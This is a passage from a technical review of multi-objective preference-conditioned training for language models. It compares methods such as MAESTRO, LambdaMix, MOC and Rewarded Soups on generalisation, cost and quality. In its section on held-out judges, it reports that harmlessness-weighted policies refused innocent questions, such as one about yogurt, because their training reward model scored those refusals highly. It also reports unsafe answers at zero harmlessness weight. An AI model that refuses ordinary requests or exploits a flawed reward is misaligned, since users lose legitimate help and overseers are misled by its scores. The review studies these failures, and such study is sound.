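Many published Pareto fronts are plotted only at preference vectors the model saw in training. Gupta and colleagues round MO-ODPO's training weights to one decimal place and then plot its fronts at the same eleven values. These fronts show how well the model learned those weightings, but not how it would behave at an unseen one such as 0.37. MOC's main results have the same limitation.

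With two objectives, this hardly matters in practice, because an operator can round each request to the nearest tenth. In the four-answer example, rounding lowers the weighted score by at most 0.015.

Other methods sample weights continuously, so almost every test vector, such as (0.3, 0.7), is technically new. The amount of training on nearby vectors matters more. If a developer draws 30,000 preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 5, the model trains on about 1,500 with a helpfulness weight within 0.01 of 0.5, but only about two with a weight within 0.01 of 0.95.

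The problem grows with the number of objectives, because randomly drawn preference vectors land near the corners less often. Test grids also get sparser. With three objectives, a full grid has 66 vectors, but Lee and colleagues test 13 and *One Model for All* tests 11.

*One Model for All* argues that extrapolation is impossible by definition because its training set includes both corners, so every valid preference vector lies between vectors used in training. This is geometrically true, but it doesn't show that the model transfers well to unseen preferences, since the same would be true of a model trained only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which would have to interpolate everything in between.

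A more informative experiment would train one model without a band of weights, say from 0.6 to 0.8, and a second model without the gap. Comparing the two inside the band would show how much performance is lost by not training there. MODULI's tests with missing robot recordings come close to this, and the model performed better when the gaps were inside the recorded range than when the ends were missing. The main experiments on MOC, MAESTRO, MO-ODPO and LambdaMix don't include such a comparison.

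### A sparsely trained region in LambdaMix

LambdaMix offers some indirect evidence, because its widening schedule of four training vectors happens to leave a gap on one side of the centre, where only four or five updates use a weight between 0.5 and 0.9. The vector moving towards (1, 0) passes 0.9 after about 18 of the 500 updates, and only one update in four uses it. The same is true of the vector moving towards (0, 1). The random vector adds updates at intermediate weights, but only on the other side of the centre.

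The model still produced sensible results across the range on at least some tasks. On maths problems with formatting instructions, every increase in the accuracy weight made Qwen3.6-27B more accurate and less compliant with the instructions. Over the sweep, accuracy rose from 0.470 to 0.953 and compliance fell from 0.978 to 0.745. Olmo 3 7B's scores also never reversed direction on this task.

The orderly sweep is probably due largely to the interface, because LambdaMix's averaged parameters at 0.7 lie between those at 0.5 and 1.0 whether or not training ever used 0.7. But an orderly sweep doesn't mean that the intermediate settings are optimal, and more training at 0.7 might have improved both scores there.

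### More objectives

To add an objective after training, an operator first needs a way to specify it to the model. LambdaMix would need a new adapter, and CLP would need a new copy of some of its parameters, so both would need more training. A prompted model can accept a description of the new objective without more training, though it may not follow it.

Published tests with more objectives show that a method can handle them, but not that a trained model can pick up another one, because every objective tested was also used in training. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together. *One Model for All* did the same with MOC and also ran it on the six nutrients of the fruit tree, where MOC reached a hypervolume of 15,606, compared with 5,742 for PPO on weighted sums.

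Control also seems to get harder with three objectives. The correlation between each weight and its own score (Kendall's tau again) was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness, compared with 0.23, 0.43 and 0.34 for RiC. These correlations use individual scores rather than angles, so they aren't directly comparable with MOC's perfect results for two objectives.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) come closest to a real transfer test in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite text on requests to change one attribute, either reading difficulty or formality, and then asked it to change both at once.

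They score each attribute from 0 to 1. The side-effect score is the distance a text moves at right angles to the requested change, divided by the total distance it moves. Suppose a text scores 0.4 on difficulty and one other attribute, and the user asks only to raise difficulty to 0.8. If the rewrite scores 0.7 on both, the text has moved 0.42 in total and 0.30 in the unwanted direction, so its side-effect score is 0.71, compared with 0 for a perfect rewrite.

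Difficult texts tend to be formal, so making a text harder and less formal goes against the usual pattern. After training, average side effects on requests like this fell slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317, while those on requests to move both attributes the same way rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The gap between the two kinds of request narrowed mainly because of that rise, so it is weak evidence that practice with single objectives carries over to combinations, although Chang and colleagues see it as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. And since the model had trained on both attributes, even a clear success wouldn't have shown that it could handle a new one.

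### Different objectives

MAESTRO takes its objectives from a text prefix, so an operator can change them by editing the prefix. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prefix, and tested it on humour and helpfulness. They also tested the reverse swap, and ran both on BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH.

The transferred policy covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained starting model did with the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference rather than learning a mapping tied to its training objectives.

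That would be an important result, but the two pairs of objectives overlap a lot. Both include helpfulness, which the prompt describes as a "thorough, professional, fact-rich response with details". The prompt describes humorous replies as brief and casual, and the humour classifier scores such replies above long explanations. A policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness has already learned to write full answers when the helpfulness percentage is high and short refusals when it is low. If the prompt specifies 80% humour and 20% helpfulness, the policy could ignore the word "humour", give a short answer because the helpfulness percentage is low, and possibly still raise its humour score.

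The correlations between the reward models' scores make this more plausible. On the starting model's answers to BeaverTails prompts, helpfulness had a rank correlation of −0.66 with harmlessness and −0.43 with humour. Anything that makes an answer less helpful therefore tends to raise the other two scores.

The "four to five times" figure also depends on a weak baseline, because the starting model barely responded to the prompts. Comparing the transferred policy with one trained on the new pair is more informative. Lee and colleagues describe the transferred policy as tracing most of a front.

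Two controls would help show whether the policy follows preferences in general or only responds to the helpfulness percentage. One would use a pair without helpfulness, such as harmlessness and humour. The other would replace "humour" with a meaningless word. If scores still moved just as far, the policy would only be following the helpfulness percentage. Until someone runs tests like these, the prefix swap is good evidence that some of the training transfers to related objectives, but little evidence about unrelated ones.

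### Different judges

A model can also follow its training rewards perfectly without doing what people mean by "helpful" or "harmless". To check for this, Lee and colleagues scored each method's existing answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on.

MAESTRO still had the best Pareto front on both BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH. RiC's front was well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RiC's imitation training, which ties it closely to the reward models that scored its training examples.

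The new scores also showed a fault in every method. On Anthropic-HH, with most of the weight on harmlessness, the policies refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training scored these refusals positively, but the held-out model scored them negatively. As a result, the harmlessness-heavy half of every front got worse on both objectives. The problem didn't appear on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and a refusal is usually right, so Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison.

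The yogurt refusals matter more than the ranking of the methods. In a sweep scored by the original reward model, they would look like excellent steering, because more weight on harmlessness produced more "harmless" answers. Testing more preference vectors with that reward model wouldn't have revealed the problem, and comparing methods wouldn't reveal it either if they had all learned the same bad behavior.

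Other studies check less of the range or use no separate judge. Gupta and colleagues had Gemini compare answers only at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves out the corners, where a flawed reward model has the most influence. On their comment-rewriting task, Karouzos and Aletras use the same two scorers for training and testing, and they caution that a good privacy score doesn't mean a rewrite protects its author. Their maths task is less prone to this problem because they check answers against known solutions.

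### Side effects in general-purpose models

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) tests how well ordinary language models follow requests for different behaviour without training on preference vectors. The researchers gave six small models lists of principles to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", then asked each model whether it would make various other statements. More principles generally moved the answers further in the intended direction. But many models started out leaning one way, and moved more easily in one direction than the other. Several, for example, moved further when steered away from utilitarianism than when steered towards it.

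A conditioned model could inherit this kind of imbalance from its starting point. Equal weights may then produce outputs that are far from balanced, and equal changes in the weights may have very different effects.

Chang and colleagues ran a larger test on rewriting, in which they gave models 64 texts and 32 requests for each. They scored the rewrites on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request changed three of these and left the fourth alone. Steering error is the distance between the requested scores and the actual ones.

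Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guesses. Larger models were better at judging how much to change the text, but side effects remained common. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median side-effect score, 0.718, which is almost the same as in the earlier example where formality rose as much as reading difficulty. Its error was higher for requests to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions (0.535) than in the same direction (0.404).

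Better prompts helped the models judge the size of a change but didn't eliminate the side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, slightly lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. So even a small model can produce good rewrites, but not reliably.

Reinforcement learning on only difficulty and formality cut Llama 3.1 8B's mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts from the untrained model. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but this measure unfairly favored the untrained model. It avoided side effects on 13% of requests by copying the original text unchanged, which it stopped doing after training.

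The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, are from 2025, so current models may well make smaller errors. Even if they do, hypervolume, span and reversals measure only the objectives in the preference vector. A conditioned model could do well on all three while its answers also became shorter, more formal or less accurate as the weights changed. Preference weights are less specific than target scores, and someone who asks for more harmlessness hasn't asked for everything else to stay the same, but they would probably still want to know what else changes.

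### Zero weight on harmlessness

At the corners of the simplex, a user can switch an objective off. The resulting behaviour can be bad even if the model has generalised as intended.

With no weight on harmlessness, the reward does not discourage harmful answers. Training for helpfulness alone tends to even favour answers with low harmlessness scores, because the two scores are negatively correlated. The KL penalty is the main restraint, so the model's safety at this weighting depends a lot on how safe the starting model was.

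In one of Karouzos and Aletras's examples, the restraint seems to have worked. They asked LambdaMix, trained from Qwen3.5-9B, about manipulation techniques in marketing. It declined when all the weight was on harmlessness, and offered to discuss ethical marketing instead. When the weight was all on helpfulness, it explained how a high "original price" makes a discount look better, but added that ethical marketing relies on transparency. LambdaMix might have left out this caveat if its starting model had had weaker safety training.

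An objective missing from the preference vector has zero weight at every setting. *One Model for All* trained one version of MOC on only humour and helpfulness, then asked it how to get close to a crocodile without being snapped at. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggested approaching slowly or throwing food as a distraction. With equal weights, it recommended magical enchantments and leather armour. Safety was not one of the objectives, so no weighting of humour and helpfulness instructs the model to put the user's safety first.

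At the opposite corner, a school that asks for 100% harmlessness may get an assistant that won't answer ordinary questions about food, as in the yogurt refusals.

A minimum weight on harmlessness doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, though it is the obvious way to follow Karouzos and Aletras's sensible advice to test and restrict the available settings. In the four-answer example, a harmlessness weight of at least 0.4 is enough to rule out A, the full answer without caution. But on a prompt where safeguards get in the way, B's helpfulness might be 0.2 instead of 0.7. At a harmlessness weight of 0.4, A would then score 0.64 and the next best answer, D, would score 0.56, so the model would give the unsafe answer even though the user had stayed within the limit. Gupta and colleagues make the same point about MO-ODPO, writing that weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

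Operators therefore need to check the model's answers as well as limit the weights, and they should test the middle of the weight range as well as its ends. Of the three marketing answers that Karouzos and Aletras show, the one with the lowest harmlessness score came at equal weights, so testing only the ends would have missed it.

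## Conditioned training compared with combining separate models

Like conditioning, combining separate models can serve preferences that weren't seen in training. An operator trains a few specialists, usually one per objective, and combines them when a request comes in. The resulting blend usually hasn't been trained on the requested preference weights, so its quality depends on the combination rule.

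### Mixing predictions

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and others introduced in 2024, runs every specialist on the same text and averages their log-probabilities for the next token, using the preference vector as weights.

This rule follows from the KL-regularised solution given earlier. A specialist for objective *m* has all its weight on that objective, so its ideal policy π_m is proportional to π_ref × e^(*r*ₘ/β). Averaging log-probabilities means raising each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying:

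π₁^*w*₁ × π₂^*w*₂ ∝ π_ref^(*w*₁ + *w*₂) × e^((*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂)/β) = π_ref × e^(*w*·*r*/β)

The last step works because the weights sum to one. The result is the ideal policy for *w*, even though no specialist was trained on *w*.

In the four-answer example with β = 0.1, this recovers the compromise that both specialists almost never choose:

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
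| Harmlessness specialist | 0% | 4% | 84% | 11% |
| Average of their probabilities | 48% | 4% | 42% | 6% |
| Average of their log-probabilities | 12% | 55% | 12% | 20% |

B, the answer with safeguards, comes out on top because A and C are each nearly impossible under one of the specialists.

However, the identity holds for whole answers, whereas MOD mixes predictions one token at a time. Suppose A and B begin with "Sure", while C and D begin with "Sorry". Mixing the predictions for the first word and then for the rest gives B 66% of the time instead of 55%. That error is harmless here, but it isn't guaranteed to be small in general.

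The derivation also assumes perfect specialists. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for two specialists that each fall short of their optimum by ε. If λ is the weight on the second objective, the mixture's shortfall is at most a constant times

((1 − λ) × *C*₁^λ + λ × *C*₂^(1−λ) + 1/*p*²) × ε

*C*₁ is the largest ratio of the first specialist's probability for an answer to the second's, and *C*₂ is the largest ratio the other way. *p* is the smallest probability that either specialist gives to any relevant answer. In the four-answer example, *p* is about 1 in 9,600, so the last term alone is about 92 million. That is far too large to predict real losses, but the formula shows that mixing is most fragile when one specialist gives almost no probability to the other's answers.

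Without a KL penalty, mixing can fail completely. Wang and colleagues give an example with three answers that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Each specialist always gives the answer that scores 1 on its own objective. The third answer is best at equal weights, but it has zero probability under both specialists, so no mixture can produce it. When Wang and colleagues ran this example, averaging the specialists' parameters also failed, while their jointly trained method, CLP, found the third answer.

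A very weak penalty is almost as bad in practice. At β = 0.01, each ideal specialist would give B about once in ten trillion answers. The formula could still recover B from those probabilities, but a real specialist would never produce B during training and so would never get feedback on it.

### Averaging parameters

Rewarded Soups averages the specialists' parameters before generation, using the same weighted sum as CLP:

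θ(*w*) = Σₘ *w*ₘθₘ

No similar derivation supports this rule, because a network's predictions aren't linear in its parameters. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of *x* as max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0). Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the parameters of the original and swapped networks sets both hidden weights to zero, so the output is always zero.

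Specialists need the same architecture and the same starting model to avoid this kind of mismatch. If training then changes the parameters only slightly, predictions change almost linearly with the parameters, and averaging parameters is close to mixing log-probabilities. For larger changes, the method relies on linear mode connectivity, the empirical finding that networks on the straight line between two trained networks often work well too. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reports that experiments on several large tasks supported its "working hypotheses". There is good evidence that averaging often works, but it is not guaranteed to work for a new pair of specialists.

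Comparing Rewarded Soups with full CLP is a good test of joint training because the two differ mainly in how they train their parameters. In a summarisation test with three rewards, Wang and colleagues found that full CLP consistently did better for mixed weights, while Rewarded Soups did better when all the weight was on one reward, where it is the model trained for that reward alone. When Gemini compared summaries, it favoured full CLP over Rewarded Soups by 4.9% and the attention variant over Rewarded Soups by 9.5%, but it favoured Rewarded Soups over the logit variant by 3.1%.

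One likely reason for the weaker blends is that averaging at equal weights halves the change each specialist learned. If the two changes affect mostly different parameters, the blend is only half as helpful and half as harmless as it could be. Karouzos and Aletras also tried task arithmetic, which scales each specialist's change separately, so the scales needn't sum to one. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task with Qwen3.5-9B, one of their 25 settings was at least as good as all the others on both objectives. Its hypervolume was 0.760, compared with 0.743 for ordinary averaging. That setting probably used more of both changes than averaging allows.

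Bone Soups (Xie et al., 2025) trains its specialists on skewed mixtures of the rewards. With two objectives, the specialists' reward weights are (β, 1 − β) and (1 − β, β), where β now sets the skew, not the KL penalty. The method then converts the user's preference vector into merging coefficients that account for the skew. With β = 0.7, a natural choice for a preference vector of (0.6, 0.4) is three-quarters of the first specialist and one-quarter of the second, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

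Each specialist has then learned something about both objectives, which should improve the blends. But the same calculation for (0.9, 0.1) gives coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, and at β = 0.6 they become 2.5 and −1.5. The two specialists also become more alike as β approaches 0.5, so the blend has to magnify small differences between them. This may be why Lee and colleagues saw the front collapse at some values of β, particularly 0.6, which they say the original paper recommends. They used 0.7 in their main comparison, and left out a step that extrapolates beyond the specialists because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set.

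### Routing and guidance

Li and others introduced hierarchical mixture of experts (HoE) in 2026. It trains small routers to mix the adapters closest to the requested preference. Lee and colleagues explain that HoE extracts these adapters from existing single-objective models and freezes them. Karouzos and Aletras adapted the method to use one adapter for each of two objectives and a third that merges the two.

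HoE therefore assumes that the frozen adapters contain a good answer for every preference, or can produce one when mixed. This assumption held much better for some models than others. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task with Olmo 3 7B, ten of HoE's eleven settings were not dominated by any other setting, and there was one reversal. With Qwen3.5-9B, only two settings were non-dominated, and there were eight reversals.

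PARM (Lin et al., 2025) leaves the language model frozen and steers it with a reward model that takes the preference vector as input. The reward model scores possible next tokens, and these scores shift the language model's probabilities. According to Karouzos and Aletras, an earlier method called GenARM needed a separate reward model for each objective. PARM is partly a conditioned method because a single reward model learns to serve all the preferences.

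PARM's main assumption is that scores for unfinished text are good predictors of the finished answer's score. This could fail when an answer starts well and only becomes harmful near the end. Like other methods that start from a frozen model, PARM will have difficulty producing answers that the frozen model almost never gives.

### Training costs

Two studies report comparable figures for how much training several approaches require. The first column comes from Lee and colleagues, who used BeaverTails, and the second from Karouzos and Aletras.

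| Approach | GPU hours | Answers generated in training |
|---|---|---|
| One conditioned model (MAESTRO, LambdaMix) | 8.95 | 32,000 |
| One specialist per objective, then averaging | 18.53 | 64,000 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | not tested |
| HoE | not tested | 96,000 |
| One specialist per preference vector | 101.94 for eleven | 160,000 for five |

Conditioned training saves time mainly because it needs fewer runs. Each Rewarded Soups specialist took about 9.3 hours to train, slightly longer than MAESTRO's single run. At that rate, training specialists for ten objectives would take about 93 hours. A conditioned model would still need only one run, though probably a longer one, because it would have to learn many more trade-offs.

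Conditioned training doesn't always take less compute. Panacea, which is also conditioned, took 20.37 hours in the same comparison, more than either kind of soup. The count of generated answers also leaves out the work of scoring them with reward models. LambdaMix scores each of its 32,000 answers on both objectives, which makes 64,000 scores. Two specialists generate 64,000 answers but need only one score for each, so they require the same number of scores.

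The training budget is also partly the researchers' choice. Gupta and colleagues trained MO-ODPO for two epochs and each of two specialists for one, so both approaches took the same total training time. MO-ODPO still achieved better trade-offs than the averaged specialists, which suggests that conditioning can make better use of a fixed budget as well as reduce the budget needed.

### Serving costs

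The approaches that are cheap to train aren't necessarily cheap to run. With two objectives, their main costs are:

| Approach | Models or adapters to keep | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | One | A longer prompt |
| Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups | Two | One merge per new preference vector |
| MOD | Two | A second model run for every token |
| HoE, as tested | Three adapters | Routing between adapters |
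| PARM | A language model and a reward model | A reward-model run for every token |

Wang and colleagues timed a related method that runs two models, mixing a trained model with its starting point. It took nearly twice as long as CLP to generate answers to 1,000 prompts. Unlike parameter averaging, MOD can combine models with different architectures if they share a vocabulary.

Researchers disagree about how much the overhead of merging matters. Gupta and colleagues list higher serving overhead as a drawback of Rewarded Soups and CLP, since each query may need a new merge. Wang and colleagues consider the overhead of a single merge minor. A rough calculation supports their view for a single user, since averaging two seven-billion-parameter models takes about 21 billion operations, roughly what one such model needs to generate one or two tokens.

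Merged models take a lot of memory when a server must handle many preferences at once. A merged seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so separate copies for twenty users with different preference vectors would take about 280 gigabytes. If the specialists are low-rank adapters, the server can avoid these copies in the same way as with LambdaMix. A soup of adapters then takes about the same resources to serve as LambdaMix, and the remaining differences are in training and quality.

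### Where combining does as well or better

Karouzos and Aletras give the broadest comparison of quality. The table shows hypervolume and uses the normalised version of LambdaMix. "Other conditioned" is the best of four methods they adapted from other papers: prompting, Panacea, MOC and PRISM, which combines jointly trained branches for each reward.

| Task and model | LambdaMix | HoE | Averaged specialists | Other conditioned |
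|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful–harmless, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.784 | 0.624 | 0.440 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.747 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.776 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.796 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.414 | 0.404 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.581 | 0.593 | 0.542 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.686 | 0.685 | 0.522 |
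| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.606 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.383 |

On Olmo, HoE beat LambdaMix on other measures as well as hypervolume. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, its spans were 6.1 and 6.6, compared with 3.7 and 4.9 for LambdaMix, and its mean weighted return was also higher. But HoE used three times as many training answers. Olmo also had the most room to improve, since its hypervolume on this task was 0.367 before training, while the Qwen models started at 0.620 or higher. It would be useful to know whether LambdaMix would catch up if it were trained on 96,000 answers.

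On the rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, HoE and plain averaging of specialist models both beat LambdaMix with its default normalisation. Without normalisation, LambdaMix reached 0.438 and narrowly beat both.

Combining separate models also does better in some results from studies that favour conditioning overall. For example, Bone Soups achieved higher weighted returns than MAESTRO on summarisation. Lee and colleagues describe the two methods' fronts for humour and helpfulness as comparable, although MAESTRO's hypervolume on BeaverTails was clearly higher.

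In the MO-ODPO study, averaging online-DPO specialists also gave a wider range than MO-ODPO, so it would be the better choice for someone who mostly wants the extremes. Its trade-offs between the extremes were weaker, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the specialists doing poorly on the objective they weren't trained on.

Each of these four research groups designed one of the conditioned methods it tested. The groups had more reason to tune their own method than the competing ones, and sometimes had to build the competing ones themselves. The last two columns of the table give a fairer comparison, because Karouzos and Aletras invented neither averaging nor the other conditioned methods. Averaging did better in six of the ten rows, including all four maths rows, though it used twice as many training answers. LambdaMix's lead therefore doesn't show that conditioned training in general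 is better than combining separate models.

### Adding an objective later

Combining separate models has a practical advantage when the objectives change. To add humour to a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness models, developers train one more specialist and leave the others alone. Similarly, if they replace a harmlessness reward model that wrongly rewarded refusals of harmless requests, they need to retrain only the harmlessness specialist.

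Adding an objective to a conditioned model would normally require another full run with all the objectives. At the BeaverTails rates, an extra specialist takes about 9.3 GPU hours and a new MAESTRO run takes about nine, or somewhat more with three objectives. Retraining therefore does not clearly take more compute, at least at this scale. Combining specialists has a clearer advantage when someone else has already trained a suitable one from the same starting model.

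Adding humour may also take more than training a new specialist. MOD would have to run a third model for every token, and HoE would need new routers. Bone Soups could add one more skewed specialist, but the old ones would never have trained on humour. PARM would need to retrain its reward model, though not the language model. In every case, developers would have to test the new blends, because two specialists that average well together may not average well with a third.

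With MAESTRO, an operator can add an objective by editing the prompt, which may avoid another training run. The prefix-swap experiment gives some reason to try this with a related objective before retraining. However, the experiment only replaced one of the two objectives, so it doesn't show whether the model could balance three.
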